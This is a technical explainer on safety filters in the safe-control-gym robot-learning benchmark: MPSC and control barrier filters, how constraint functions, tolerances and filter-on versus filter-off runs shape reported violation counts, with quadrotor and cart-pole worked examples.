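# Safety filters in safe-control-gym: how constraints, tolerances and filter-on or filter-off runs shape reported violations

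## What safe-control-gym provides and what a safety filter does in it

safe-control-gym is an open-source simulation benchmark for robot controllers that have to respect limits, such as a cart that must stay on its stretch of track or a drone that must stay inside a box. Angela Schoellig's group at the University of Toronto wrote it. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, introduced it as a preprint, and the journal version followed in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2022. Among other things, researchers use it to test a learned controller together with a safety filter: a module between controller and system that passes safe actions and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. The test yields a count of how often the system broke its limits, and that count depends on a good many choices besides the quality of the controller.

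The suite grew out of a mismatch between control engineering and reinforcement learning. Control engineers usually write down a robot's equations of motion and design the controller from them, whereas reinforcement learning researchers let a program improve by trial and error. The standard interface in reinforcement learning, OpenAI's Gym, treats the robot as a black box that takes an action and returns an observation and a score. According to the group's project page, *Safe Robot Learning*, Gym has had limited appeal to control researchers because it lacks analytical models and constraint specifications. Earlier safety benchmarks such as OpenAI's safety-gym did evaluate constraints but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, offered no symbolic equations. The filters in the suite need such equations because they work by prediction.

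safe-control-gym therefore carries two descriptions of every robot. PyBullet, a physics engine with a Python interface, moves the simulated robot. CasADi, a framework for symbolic mathematics and optimisation, holds the equations of motion, the cost function and the constraints as expressions that a program can differentiate or hand to a solver. The environment returns these expressions each time it resets, and at every step it returns the current constraint values in a dictionary called `info`. A filter takes its nominal model (the equations of motion it predicts with) from the CasADi side, while the robot it is supposed to protect moves according to PyBullet.

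Users can deliberately make the two descriptions disagree. The suite can randomise masses and lengths, apply outside forces to the robot, and add noise, steps or impulses to the actions and observations. In several experiments, Yuan and colleagues gave controllers an incorrect model on purpose to test how well they performed with it.

### The systems and the tasks

The original suite had three systems, and the group later added a quadrotor that flies in all three dimensions.

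| System | State | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Cart position and velocity, pole angle and angular velocity: $(x, \dot{x}, \theta, \dot{\theta})$ | Horizontal force $F$ on the cart |
| 1D quadrotor | Height and vertical velocity: $(z, \dot{z})$ | Total thrust $T$ |
| 2D quadrotor | Horizontal and vertical position, pitch angle, and their rates: $(x, \dot{x}, z, \dot{z}, \theta, \dot{\theta})$ | Thrusts $T_1, T_2$ of two rotor pairs |
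| 3D quadrotor | Position, velocity, roll, pitch and yaw angles, and angular rates (12 numbers) | Thrusts of the four rotors |

The 1D quadrotor is the simplest of these, with a single equation of motion, $\ddot{z} = T/m - g$, where $m$ is the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The 2D quadrotor is harder to keep within limits because it has no sideways thruster. Its horizontal acceleration is $\ddot{x} = \sin\theta\,(T_1 + T_2)/m$, so it has to tilt before it can brake, and a filter has to intervene some distance before the drone reaches a horizontal limit. None of the systems is stable without control, so a filter cannot make a drone safe by cutting the motors.

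The suite has two kinds of task, stabilisation and trajectory tracking. In stabilisation, the controller has to bring the system to an equilibrium, such as the pole standing upright, and hold it there. In tracking, it has to follow a moving reference, which can be a circle, sine curve, square or lemniscate (figure-eight). Reward and constraints conflict most easily in tracking. Yuan and colleagues included what they call an "impossible" tracking task, with constraints narrower than the reference path. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) similarly sets the 3D quadrotor's position limits 5% inside the full extent of the figure-eight, so a policy that tracked the path perfectly would violate the constraints on every lap.

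### Policy, reward and PPO

A policy is a rule that maps the current state to an action. In the learned controllers discussed here, the policy is a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task. It begins at a starting state and runs for a fixed number of control steps, unless some condition ends it early. The environment gives a reward at each step, and the return is the sum of these rewards over the episode.

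The suite's default reward is the negative of a cost that control engineers have long used,

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{L} e_i^\top Q\, e_i \;+\; \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} d_i^\top R\, d_i\Big),$$

where $e_i$ is the gap between the state and its reference at step $i$, $d_i$ is the same gap for the input, $L$ is the number of control steps, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how heavily each error counts. For cart-pole stabilisation there is also the traditional alternative of one point per step for as long as the pole stays up. Neither formula mentions the constraints. A policy that maximises such a reward respects the limits only where doing so happens to help with the task, unless someone adds a penalty.

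Most of the experiments with filters in this suite use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates which actions did better than expected, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. It does not use the equations of motion. PPO is an on-policy method, so it learns only from actions the current policy produced, which is a complication when a filter replaces those actions during training.

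PPO does not guarantee that the constraints will hold. In the cart-pole stabilisation runs of Yuan and colleagues, plain PPO spent less time in violation as training went on, presumably because a cart that balances its pole near the target rarely reaches the limits. It still spent more time in violation than the runs with a control barrier filter.

### One control step with a filter

The 3D quadrotor experiment of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues makes a convenient example. The controller acts 50 times a second, and an episode of five seconds has 250 steps. At step $k$ the following happens:

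1. The policy reads the state $\mathbf{x}_k$ and proposes four rotor thrusts. This is the uncertified action, $\mathbf{u}_{\text{uncert},k} = \pi(\mathbf{x}_k)$.
2. The filter takes the state and the uncertified action and uses the nominal model to predict whether the action keeps the constraints and leaves a safe way to carry on afterwards. If it does, the action goes through unchanged. If it doesn't, the filter substitutes the nearest action that does. Either way the output is the certified action $\mathbf{u}_{\text{cert},k}$, and the difference between the two actions is the correction.
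3. The simulator applies the certified action until the next control step. PyBullet typically works on a much finer clock than the controller: at 1000 physics steps a second, one action lasts for 20 of them.
4. The environment evaluates each constraint function $c(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{u})$. The constraint holds when $c$ is at most zero, and a positive value is a violation.

This is a filter-on run. In a filter-off run the simulator receives the uncertified action as it stands, and everything else stays the same.

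"Unsafe" in the second step also covers actions that make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a 1D quadrotor must stay above the floor, is falling at 2 m/s, and can manage at most 5 m/s² of net upward acceleration. It needs $v^2/2a = 0.4$ m to stop. At a height of 0.3 m the constraint still holds, and it will hold at the next control step too, since the drone drops only about 4 cm in that time. But even at full power the drone reaches the floor 0.2 seconds later, after ten control steps. A useful filter has to intervene while the drone is still above 0.4 m, even though the constraint is satisfied there. This is why the filter in the quadrotor experiment plans 20 steps ahead.

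The filter's prediction (step 2) and the environment's evaluation (step 4) are separate computations, though someone reading a paper can easily mistake them for one. The filter uses the nominal model to predict an action's effect before the action is applied, and the environment later evaluates what happened in the simulation. If the user has switched on an action disturbance, it alters the action after the filter has certified it, so the robot does not receive exactly the certified action.

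A filter may also allow small violations by design. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a good nominal model, with a largest measured one-step prediction error of 0.0205 (a norm over the whole state, which combines metres and radians). They also softened the state constraints with slack variables, which let the filter's optimisation exceed a constraint for a penalty, so that the solver would always return an answer. Although they filtered every training action and started every episode from a state the filter could certify, 0.22% of training steps still violated the constraints, which they attributed to the softening.

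A cautious filter will sometimes correct an action that would not have violated a constraint, so the number of corrections is not a count of the violations it prevented.

### Which filters ship with the suite, and for which systems

The repository's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym* page reproduces, lists three safety filters:

- **MPSC** (model predictive safety certification) searches for a safe plan over a finite horizon and applies only its first action.
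- **CBF** (control barrier function) uses a function of the state that is non-negative in a safe region, and limits how fast the action may let that function fall.
- **Neural Network CBF** does the same, but learns from data how far the nominal model gets that rate of change wrong.

The README also lists a Safety Layer under controllers. It is easy to confuse with a safety filter because both replace a proposed action with a nearby one, but they differ in the prior information they use and how far ahead they check. Yuan and colleagues describe the layer as a set of neural networks that learn a linear approximation of the state constraints in a separate pre-training phase, with no prior model of the robot. The layer then stays fixed while PPO trains with it. It is meant to prevent a violation at the next time step only, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note, whereas the filters are meant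 to ensure safety for all future time. In the falling-drone example, a next-step check would not trigger a correction at 0.3 m.

Sources differ on how to classify the safety layer. *Robot Learning Weekly Exercise 8* (Toussaint and Hönig, 2024), a university problem sheet with solutions, puts the three filters under "safety certification" and the safety layer, which the code calls Safe Explorer, under methods that learn uncertain dynamics. In a results plot, "PPO with safety layer" does not mean a filter-on run of MPSC or a CBF.

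It would be natural to assume that any of the three filters runs on any of the four systems. The evidence for that is thin. The README's worked commands cover a PID controller (a classical feedback rule) on the 3D quadrotor, a linear quadratic regulator on the cart-pole and PPO on the 2D quadrotor; none of them starts a filter. What can be pinned down is narrower:

- For MPSC, the shipped example includes a configuration for trajectory tracking with the 2D quadrotor, which Toussaint and Hönig set their students to modify. The group's earliest demonstration, from 2021, ran on the cart-pole.
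- For CBFs, the results that Yuan and colleagues published are for cart-pole stabilisation, with the version that learns from data.
- For the 3D quadrotor, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran a predictive filter built on a robust nonlinear controller, and released their own code for it. The README's MPSC link leads to a file for the linear version, so their result does not show that the linked filter handles the 3D system.

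Coverage is patchy because each filter needs parts made for one particular system. A CBF needs a function whose safe region fits inside that system's constraints. MPSC needs a terminal set, which is a region at the end of the plan where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on. Someone who wants a new pairing of filter and system should expect to build these parts and check the example's configuration files before planning experiments.

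Papers that use their own filters don't show what the shipped CBF code can do either. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the benchmark is still in use, but it applies its own filter and constraints to the suite's cart-pole and 2D quadrotor tasks.

Rerunning a published comparison on the current code may not reproduce it, so the version is also worth checking. The README ties the results of the group's 2021 review article to release v0.5.0 and those of the benchmark paper to v0.6.0. A later snapshot, the *safe-control-gym* entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of scientific software, lists v1.0.0.

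The choice of policy also affects how many violations a filter can remove, as the early MPSC demonstration shows. A 2022 fork of the repository, UVA-BezzoRobotics-AMRLab's *safe-control-gym*, preserves the instructions. The script loads a pre-trained PPO policy from a folder named `unsafe_ppo_model`, and retraining that policy takes about two minutes on a laptop. An unsafe policy suits a demonstration because it gives the filter something to correct, but a large drop in violations with the filter on may then reflect a poor policy as much as a good filter.

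### Is the policy safe, or only the policy with its filter?

When a filter-on run has no violations, the policy may have proposed safe actions throughout, or the filter may have corrected unsafe actions at every other step. The environment's violation count would be zero in both cases. Running the same policy with the filter off can distinguish them.

Published results differ on whether policies trained with a safety filter still satisfy the constraints without it. In the quadrotor simulations of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, no policy violated the constraints when evaluated with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, including those trained with the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that policies trained with a CBF filter learned the constraints well enough to run without it, and that a Unitree G1 humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. The two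 studies used different robots, filters and training methods, so their findings do not directly contradict each other, and neither replaces testing a given policy with the filter on and off.

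## Defining the constraints and what counts as a violation

In safe-control-gym, a user writes each limit as a constraint function of the state and input. Yuan and colleagues state the requirement as

$$c^j(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{u}_i) \le 0 \qquad \text{for all } i \in \{0, \dots, L\},$$

where $j$ numbers the constraints and $i$ the control steps of an episode. If a cart must not go beyond 1 m, the constraint function is $c = x - 1$. At 0.9 m it equals −0.1 and the constraint holds. At 1.2 m it equals 0.2, a violation by 20 cm. It is worth saving these numbers along with the yes-or-no result, because then anyone can redo the count under a different threshold without running the experiment again.

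Because $i$ starts at zero, an episode that begins outside the limits contains a violation before the policy has acted, which can happen when the user randomises the initial state. The index also counts only control steps. The physics engine takes shorter steps, so a drone could in principle cross a limit and come back between two checks. At 50 Hz this hardly matters for position. A drone that accelerates back at 5 m/s² can stray at most $a\,\Delta t^2/8 \approx 0.25$ mm past the limit if it returns within one control step. It could matter more for angular rates, which the rotors can change faster.

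Checking constraints takes little computing time, so there is no good reason to switch it off in filter-off runs. In the README's timings, Yuan and colleagues ran the cart-pole at 24.7 times real time without constraints and disturbances and at 22.4 times with both. The quadrotor ran at 9.3 times real time without them and 7.6 times with both.

### Bounded, linear and quadratic constraints

The suite has default constraints on the state and input, and users can add bounded, linear or quadratic constraints on either or both. If a paper mentions only "default constraints", readers have to look up the numbers in the version its authors used.

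A bounded constraint keeps each variable between a lower and an upper value, $\mathbf{x}_{\min} \le \mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{x}_{\max}$. The code treats it as a linear constraint in which every bound has its own row:

$$\begin{bmatrix} I \\ -I \end{bmatrix} \mathbf{x} \;-\; \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{x}_{\max} \\ -\mathbf{x}_{\min} \end{bmatrix} \;\le\; 0.$$

A bounded constraint on three variables consists of six inequalities, so it produces six values at each step. The constraint is violated if any of these values is positive.

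A general linear constraint, $A\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} \le 0$, can also relate variables to each other. For example, $x + 0.5\,\dot{x} \le 1$ allows a cart more speed the further it is from the edge at 1 m. A quadratic constraint contains squares of the variables. The inequality $x^2 + z^2 - r^2 \le 0$ keeps a 2D quadrotor inside a circle of radius $r$, as a tether would. Bounds on $x$ and $z$ can only approximate this circle. The smallest square around it has corners 41% further out than the tether reaches, and the largest square inside it rules out 36% of the allowed area. Replacing one form of constraint with another therefore changes which states count as violations.

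The number of constraints can also affect how well a method works. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) trained PPO with the safety layer on the cart-pole under two constraints, one on cart position and one on pole angle. This combination performed badly even without disturbances. Glossop's explanation is that the layer can satisfy only one constraint at a time, so it may violate one while correcting for the other.

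### Choosing the coordinates

Users often want to limit only some of the state variables. They list the indices of these variables in a setting called `active_dims`. The code takes the corresponding rows of an identity matrix to make a selection matrix $F$, and for a linear constraint it then computes

$$c(\mathbf{x}) = A F \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}.$$

In a 2022 GitHub issue reproduced in Lightrun's *Understanding BoundedConstraint class*, a user wanted to keep the first of three state variables between 0 and 2.6. They set `active_dims` to 0 but gave bounds for all three variables, `[0, 0, 0]` and `[2.6, 0, 0]`. The code built a $6 \times 3$ matrix $A$ from these bounds. But it had overwritten the expected dimension with 1, the number of selected coordinates, so the program stopped with an error about the dimension of $A$.

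The check in the quoted code implies that the bounds need one entry per selected coordinate. For this user that means

$$F = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{b} = \begin{bmatrix} 2.6 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad c(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 - 2.6 \\ -x_1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The user had also tried shorter bounds and got a different dimension error. One maintainer thought the state vector had an unexpected length because the user was building a new environment. The maintainers later added dimension warnings and checks.

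If the program had accepted the longer bounds and ignored `active_dims` instead of raising an error, the placeholder zeros would have required the other two variables to be exactly zero, and nearly every step would have counted as a violation.

A wrong index can be worse because it may not cause an error. In the 3D quadrotor state that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use, positions and velocities alternate, so the three positions have indices 0, 2 and 4. Someone who writes `[0, 1, 2]` to constrain the positions would instead constrain $x$, the velocity in $x$, and $y$. Published descriptions of the cart-pole state disagree about the order, so index 1 could mean either cart velocity or pole angle. Yuan and colleagues put cart velocity second, while Glossop lists the units of the state disturbance as metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, which would put pole angle second.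 Resetting the environment to a known, asymmetric state and printing the vector shows which order it uses.

The limits are in YAML configuration files. Toussaint and Hönig had their students confine the 2D quadrotor to $-1 \le x \le 2$ by editing the MPSC example's file. Their solutions also cite a file of the same name in the reinforcement learning folder, and the two cited passages differ in length. Anyone who trains a policy from one folder and tests it with a filter from the other should compare the two files first, because the policy may otherwise face different limits in the test than in training. For the safety layer, they should also check the pre-training file, which adds its own constraints.

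### When does a step count as a violation?

Even with the right constraint on the right coordinate, whether a step near the boundary counts as a violation depends on whether $c = 0$ is allowed, whether the environment rounds $c$ first, how a tolerance affects the comparison, and whether the comparison uses the true state and input or noisy ones.

The README explains none of the four points. The formula of Yuan and colleagues allows $c = 0$ and contains no tolerance. The constructor code that Lightrun reproduces stores an attribute called `strict`, but the quoted lines do not include the comparison that would use it, or any rounding or tolerance. The following text therefore describes how each choice would affect the violation count and how to find out which choices an installed version makes.

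A non-strict constraint permits $c = 0$ and a strict one does not. This difference matters more for inputs than for positions, because a simulated position almost never equals its limit exactly. A policy that pushes the cart as hard as it can may command exactly the maximum force for many steps in a row. If it does so for half the episode, a strict test reports violations on 50% of steps and a non-strict test reports none. Filters also produce values of $c$ at or very near zero, because the nearest safe action often lies on a constraint.

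Solvers work to finite precision, so a filter may return an action that exceeds a bound by, say, $3 \times 10^{-9}$. Rounding $c$ to eight decimals turns this into zero, which passes a non-strict test. Under a strict test, rounding can create a violation, because $c$ also rounds to zero for an action that is inside the bound by $3 \times 10^{-9}$. Without rounding, solver error alone can produce violations that have no physical meaning. Reporting the largest value of $c$ next to the violation count makes these cases easy to recognise.

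**Tolerance.** An environment could use a tolerance $\tau$ in at least three ways. It could relax the test and count a violation only when $c > \tau$. It could tighten the test and count every step with $c > -\tau$. Or it could leave the count alone and merely flag states with $c > -\tau$ as close to the boundary, for instance so that a training script can penalise them. The documentation does not settle which of these applies, and a paper that reports "a tolerance of 0.05" without saying more has not defined its violation count. (The slack variables inside a predictive filter are a separate matter, since they affect what the filter may plan.)

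$\tau$ has the same units as $c$, so the same value means different things for different constraints. A value of 0.05 means 5 cm for a position bound and about 3 degrees for a pole angle. For the circular constraint above with $r = 1$ m, relaxing the test by 0.05 m² moves the boundary outwards by only 2.5 cm.

An observation disturbance changes what the controller receives but not the physical state. Yuan and colleagues define $c$ on the state, which suggests that the test for violations uses the true state rather than the noisy observation. Their formula is less clear about the input, because $\mathbf{u}$ could be the action before or after it is disturbed.

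The difference can be large at noise levels used in practice. Glossop tested cart-pole policies with white noise on the force, with standard deviations that reached at least 4 N. Suppose the force limit is 10 N and the policy commands 8 N. A test on the commanded force would show no violations, while a test on the disturbed force would show one on about 31% of steps. Glossop also applied observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the position limit is 1 m and the test uses the noisy position, a cart at 0.9 m would appear outside the limit on about 25% of steps, and a cart at 1.1 m would appear inside it equally often.

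The true state of a real robot is not directly available. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured their drone's pose with a motion capture system, so any position violation in flight means that the measured position violated the constraint.

A few trials on the cart-pole can show what a particular installation does. If the pole starts upright, the cart starts at rest and no force is applied, the cart should stay where the user puts it, apart from numerical error. The table assumes a position limit of 1 m and a force limit of 10 N. The tolerance should be unset except in the two rows that test it.

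| Trial | Value of $c$ | If the environment reports a violation | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command exactly 10 N | 0 | The test is strict | The test is non-strict |
| Cart at 0.97 m, tolerance 0.05 | −0.03 | The tolerance tightens the test | It does not tighten it |
| Cart at 1.03 m, tolerance 0.05 | 0.03 | The tolerance does not relax the test | It relaxes it |
| Cart at 0.8 m, constant +0.5 m on the observed position | −0.2 true, 0.3 observed | The test uses the noisy observation | It uses the true state |
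| Command 8 N, constant +4 N on the action | −2 commanded, 2 applied | The test uses the disturbed force | It uses the commanded force |

The suite's step disturbances stay constant once they begin, so they suit the last two trials. In Glossop's experiments they began two steps into the episode, so the relevant values come after that. If the environment clips forces to a physical range before it evaluates the constraint, the last trial needs a constraint well inside that range.

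### When the reference path breaks the limits

All of these settings matter more when the system spends a lot of time near a limit, and a tracking task can force it to, as the figure-eight of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues does. They used these values:

| | Simulation | Real flight |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Figure-eight in three dimensions, once in 5 s | Figure-eight in the x–y plane, twice in 15 s |
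| Stated amplitude | 2 m in x, 0.5 m in y, 1 m in z | 2 m |
| Position limits | 5% smaller than the full extent of the path | ±0.95 m in x and y |
| Velocity limits | ±2 m/s | ±2 m/s in x and y |
| Angle limits | ±0.5 rad | ±0.25 rad for roll and pitch |
| Angular rate limits | ±2 rad/s | None (the rates are not in the state) |
| Control steps | 250, at 50 Hz | 375, at 25 Hz |

How often would a drone violate the simulation limits if it followed the path perfectly? The study does not give this number, but arithmetic can supply an estimate for the x direction. Take "amplitude" in its usual sense, the distance from the centre to the furthest point, and assume that the motion is a sine:

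$$x(t) = 2 \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{5}\right), \qquad \dot{x}(t) = \frac{4\pi}{5} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{5}\right).$$

The position limit is then 1.9 m, or 0.95 of the amplitude. The absolute value of a sine wave exceeds a fraction $s$ of its amplitude for $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arccos(s)$ of the time. With $s = 0.95$, the drone exceeds the position limit on about 20% of steps. Its speed peaks at 2.51 m/s, so the 2 m/s limit corresponds to $s = 0.796$, and the drone exceeds it on about 41% of steps.

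The drone is fastest in the middle of the path and slowest at the ends, so it never breaks both limits at once and the two shares can be added. Counting only the x limits, about 62% of steps (154 of 250) are violations. The y and z limits could only increase this share. The angle limits allow the motion because, in level flight, the peak acceleration of 3.2 m/s² requires a tilt of about 0.31 rad, which is below the limit of 0.5 rad.

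The assumption about amplitude may be wrong, though. For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combine an amplitude of 2 m with position limits of ±0.95 m. Those limits are exactly 5% inside a path that runs from −1 m to 1 m, which suggests that "amplitude" means the full width of the path. If the same holds in simulation, the path is $x = \sin(2\pi t/5)$, and the perfect tracker violates a constraint in x on about 20% of steps instead of 62%. It still exceeds the 0.95 m position limit, but its speed peaks at 1.26 m/s and stays within the speed limit.

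A tolerance also changes these figures. On the wider path, relaxing the position limit by 5 cm to 1.95 m lowers the position violations from 20% to about 14% of steps, and tightening it to 1.85 m raises them to about 25%. The effect is larger on the narrower path. Relaxing the limit to 1 m, where the path ends, removes the position violations, while tightening it to 0.9 m raises them to about 29%, so two people who apply different tolerances could report 0% and 29% for the same flight and the same nominal limits.

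Perfect tracking is an idealisation, but the reward pushes policies towards it. The reward at each step in this study is $\exp(-2d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the reference position, so only perfect tracking earns the episode maximum of 250. The policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty averaged 222 per episode with the filter off.

Breaking the limits adds little reward, however. On the wider path, a drone that stops at 1.9 m instead of 2 m is 10 cm off at worst, where its reward is 0.98 instead of 1. If we ignore the time it needs to change speed, capping its speed at 2 m/s would leave it about 35 cm behind at worst, where its reward would be 0.78. It would catch up as the reference slows towards the end of the path. Over the whole lap, a policy could respect both limits in x and lose only about 6% of its return. But without a penalty or a filter, nothing in training favours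 that policy, and the policy with the highest return violates the constraints on most steps.

So a high violation count with the filter off partly reflects the task. A policy with the best possible return would have the same 62% figure, so that figure isn't evidence that PPO failed to learn control. The chosen limits also partly determine how much the count drops when the filter is on. If the path had stayed inside them, a good tracker would have left the filter far fewer violations to remove.

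A simple remedy is to run the reference trajectory through the constraint functions and report its violation count next to the policy's. If the reference violates on 20% of steps and the policy on 22%, the policy is probably just following the path. A policy that violates on 60% of steps is adding violations, such as by overshooting or oscillating. At 5%, the policy is staying inside the limits for most of the lap by tracking the reference less accurately. Totals can still mislead because a policy might cut one corner and overshoot another, which a step-by-step comparison with the reference would reveal. For stabilisation at a point well inside the limits, the reference count is zero, so every violation after a safe start comes from the controller or from disturbances.

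## Setting up a model predictive safety certification filter

An MPSC filter uses the same constraint functions as the environment's violation count, but applies them to a predicted path. It picks a plan from the safe plans that end in the terminal set, choosing one whose first action is closest to the action the policy proposed. It applies that first action and plans again at the next step. Papers also call it a predictive safety filter or a model predictive safety filter.

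### The optimisation problem

Let $H$ be the horizon, which is the number of steps the filter plans ahead. At step $k$, $\mathbf{z}_{i|k}$ is the predicted state $i$ steps later and $\mathbf{u}_{i|k}$ is the planned action. The filter solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\mathbf{u}_{0|k},\dots,\mathbf{u}_{H-1|k}} \quad & \|\mathbf{u}_{\text{uncert},k} - \mathbf{u}_{0|k}\|^2 && \text{(correction)}\\
\text{subject to} \quad & \mathbf{z}_{0|k} = \mathbf{x}_k && \text{(start)}\\
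& \bar{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{z}_{i|k}, \mathbf{u}_{i|k}) = \mathbf{z}_{i+1|k} && \text{(nominal model)}\\
& c(\mathbf{z}_{i|k}) \le -\epsilon_i && \text{(tightened constraints)}\\
& \mathbf{u}_{i|k} \in \bar{\mathbb{U}}_i && \text{(input limits)}\\
& \mathbf{z}_{H|k} \in \bar{\mathbb{X}}_{\text{term}} && \text{(terminal set)}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $i$ runs from 0 to $H-1$. The certified action is $\mathbf{u}_{0|k}$.

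The filter minimizes the squared size of its correction to the policy's action. If some valid plan begins with that action, the filter passes it unchanged. The objective doesn't include the plan's later actions. They form a backup plan, which can be as abrupt as the input limits allow because the filter will normally replace it one step later.

The prediction starts at the measured state and follows the nominal model $\bar{\mathbf{f}}$, which is the suite's CasADi equations discretized at the control time step.

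The margins $\epsilon_i$ tighten the constraints because the real system will drift from the prediction. They are separate from any tolerance in the environment. A 5 cm margin keeps the predicted path 5 cm inside the limit, but the environment still counts violations at the limit itself. The input limits are also tightened to reserve part of the actuator range for correcting drift, though the certified action can still use the full range.

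Without the terminal set, a plan could satisfy every constraint for $H$ steps and still end in a state where a crash on the next step is unavoidable.

### Why a plan now implies a plan at the next step

If the filter has found a plan at step $k$ and the nominal model is exact, the first action takes the system to the planned state $\mathbf{z}_{1|k}$. The remaining $H-1$ actions, followed by one action from the terminal controller, then form a valid plan for step $k+1$. The remaining actions lead through states that already satisfied the constraints, and the added action keeps the system inside the terminal set. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so a valid plan always exists under these conditions. This property is called recursive feasibility. The solver can choose a better plan than the one constructed here, which only serves to show that a valid plan exists.

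Nothing in the argument depends on the policy, which could propose random numbers.

With an inexact model, the system ends up near $\mathbf{z}_{1|k}$ instead of on it. Margins that grow along the horizon can leave room for this error in the rest of the plan. A state that was five steps ahead at step $k$ is four steps ahead at step $k+1$, so its required margin falls from $\epsilon_5$ to $\epsilon_4$. The difference $\epsilon_5 - \epsilon_4$ must cover what remains of the new error after a feedback controller has had four steps to reduce it.

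Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, prove recursive feasibility under three conditions. A plan must exist at the first step. The model error must stay inside a known bounded set $\mathbb{W}$ at every step. The terminal controller must be able to keep the system in the terminal set despite that error, without exceeding the input limits. An implementation also needs an accurate state measurement and a solver that finds a plan whenever one exists. For nonlinear systems, the solver may get stuck even when a plan exists.

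### From linear to nonlinear systems

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced MPSC for systems of the form $\mathbf{x}_{k+1} = A\mathbf{x}_k + B\mathbf{u}_k + \mathbf{w}_k$ with a bounded disturbance $\mathbf{w}_k$. A fixed feedback gain keeps the actual state within a set $\Omega$ around the planned state. The planned path is therefore the center of a tube with cross-section $\Omega$, and the filter shrinks the constraints by $\Omega$ at every step.

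They also showed how to estimate the tube from data, using a simulated mass on a spring with a damper whose model parameters were 20% off. From 600 sampled transitions they computed a tube that, by their calculation, covers the possible errors with probability 0.97. The published matrix for $\Omega$ implies that the tube extends about 0.15 either side of the planned position, which is limited to ±1, and about 0.29 either side of the planned velocity, which must stay between −0.4 and 1. The plan therefore loses 15% of the position range and 41% of the velocity range. In the simulation, the unfiltered input signal broke the state limits within the first few steps. The filter prevented this and changed the signal only near the edge of the safe set.

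The extension to nonlinear systems is the work of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in *Automatica* in 2021 under a new title. Here the margins grow along the horizon:

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

The parameter $\epsilon$ is the allowance for error in one step. The parameter $\rho$ describes how quickly feedback can return the system to a planned path, and a smaller value means faster recovery. Both $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_i$ are fractions of the distance from the origin to the limit.

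The test used a pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°, with $\rho = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a horizon of 20. The formula gives $\epsilon_{20} \approx 0.38$, so the terminal set is 38% smaller than it would be with a perfect model. A longer horizon is not necessarily better for this type of filter, because at 58 steps $\epsilon_i$ exceeds 1 and no room remains.

The pendulum also shows that the terminal set need not contain the task's goal. The set covered angles within 30° of hanging straight down, at low speed and with no torque. The learned policy could swing the pendulum up only if the filter could find a way back down within 20 steps. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of data, the policy swung the pendulum up without a violation.

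In the nonlinear version, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability because the model is learned from data. The theorem shows only that for every margin, the filter is safe if the model error is small enough, without giving a value for that error. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose their margins using sampled simulations, so in practice confidence in the filter depends partly on testing.

### Horizon and control rate: a quadrotor under a ceiling

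In this example, the suite's 1D quadrotor is at a height of 0.6 m, climbing at 1.5 m/s towards a ceiling at 1 m. Its net acceleration (thrust per unit mass, minus gravity) can range from −5 to +5 m/s², and the policy outputs +2 m/s². We assume an exact nominal model, so the margins are zero. The terminal set is all states at rest below the ceiling, where the drone can hover indefinitely.

At 50 Hz, each step lasts 0.02 s. After one step at +2 m/s², the drone is at 0.63 m and climbing at 1.54 m/s. Full braking reduces its speed by 0.1 m/s per step, so it needs another 16 steps to stop, the last at partial braking, and comes to rest near 0.87 m. The whole plan takes 17 steps, so it is valid with a horizon of 20, and the action passes.

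With a horizon of 10 steps, no feasible plan exists. Even under full braking, the drone needs 0.3 s (15 steps) to stop, and after ten steps it is still climbing at 0.5 m/s. Full braking would stop it safely at 0.825 m, but the filter can't confirm this within ten steps.

| Horizon at 50 Hz | Time covered | Certified action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 s | None, because no plan exists |
| 15 | 0.30 s | −5 m/s² |
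| 16 | 0.32 s | 0 m/s² |
| 17 or more | 0.34 s or more | +2 m/s², unchanged |

At horizons of 15 and 16, the filter corrects the action even though the ceiling doesn't require it. A plan of $H$ steps that must end at rest can only start from speeds up to $0.1H$ m/s, at any position. With $H = 10$, the filter therefore imposes an undeclared speed limit of 1 m/s. Someone comparing filter-on and filter-off runs might then blame the policy for corrections caused by the horizon.

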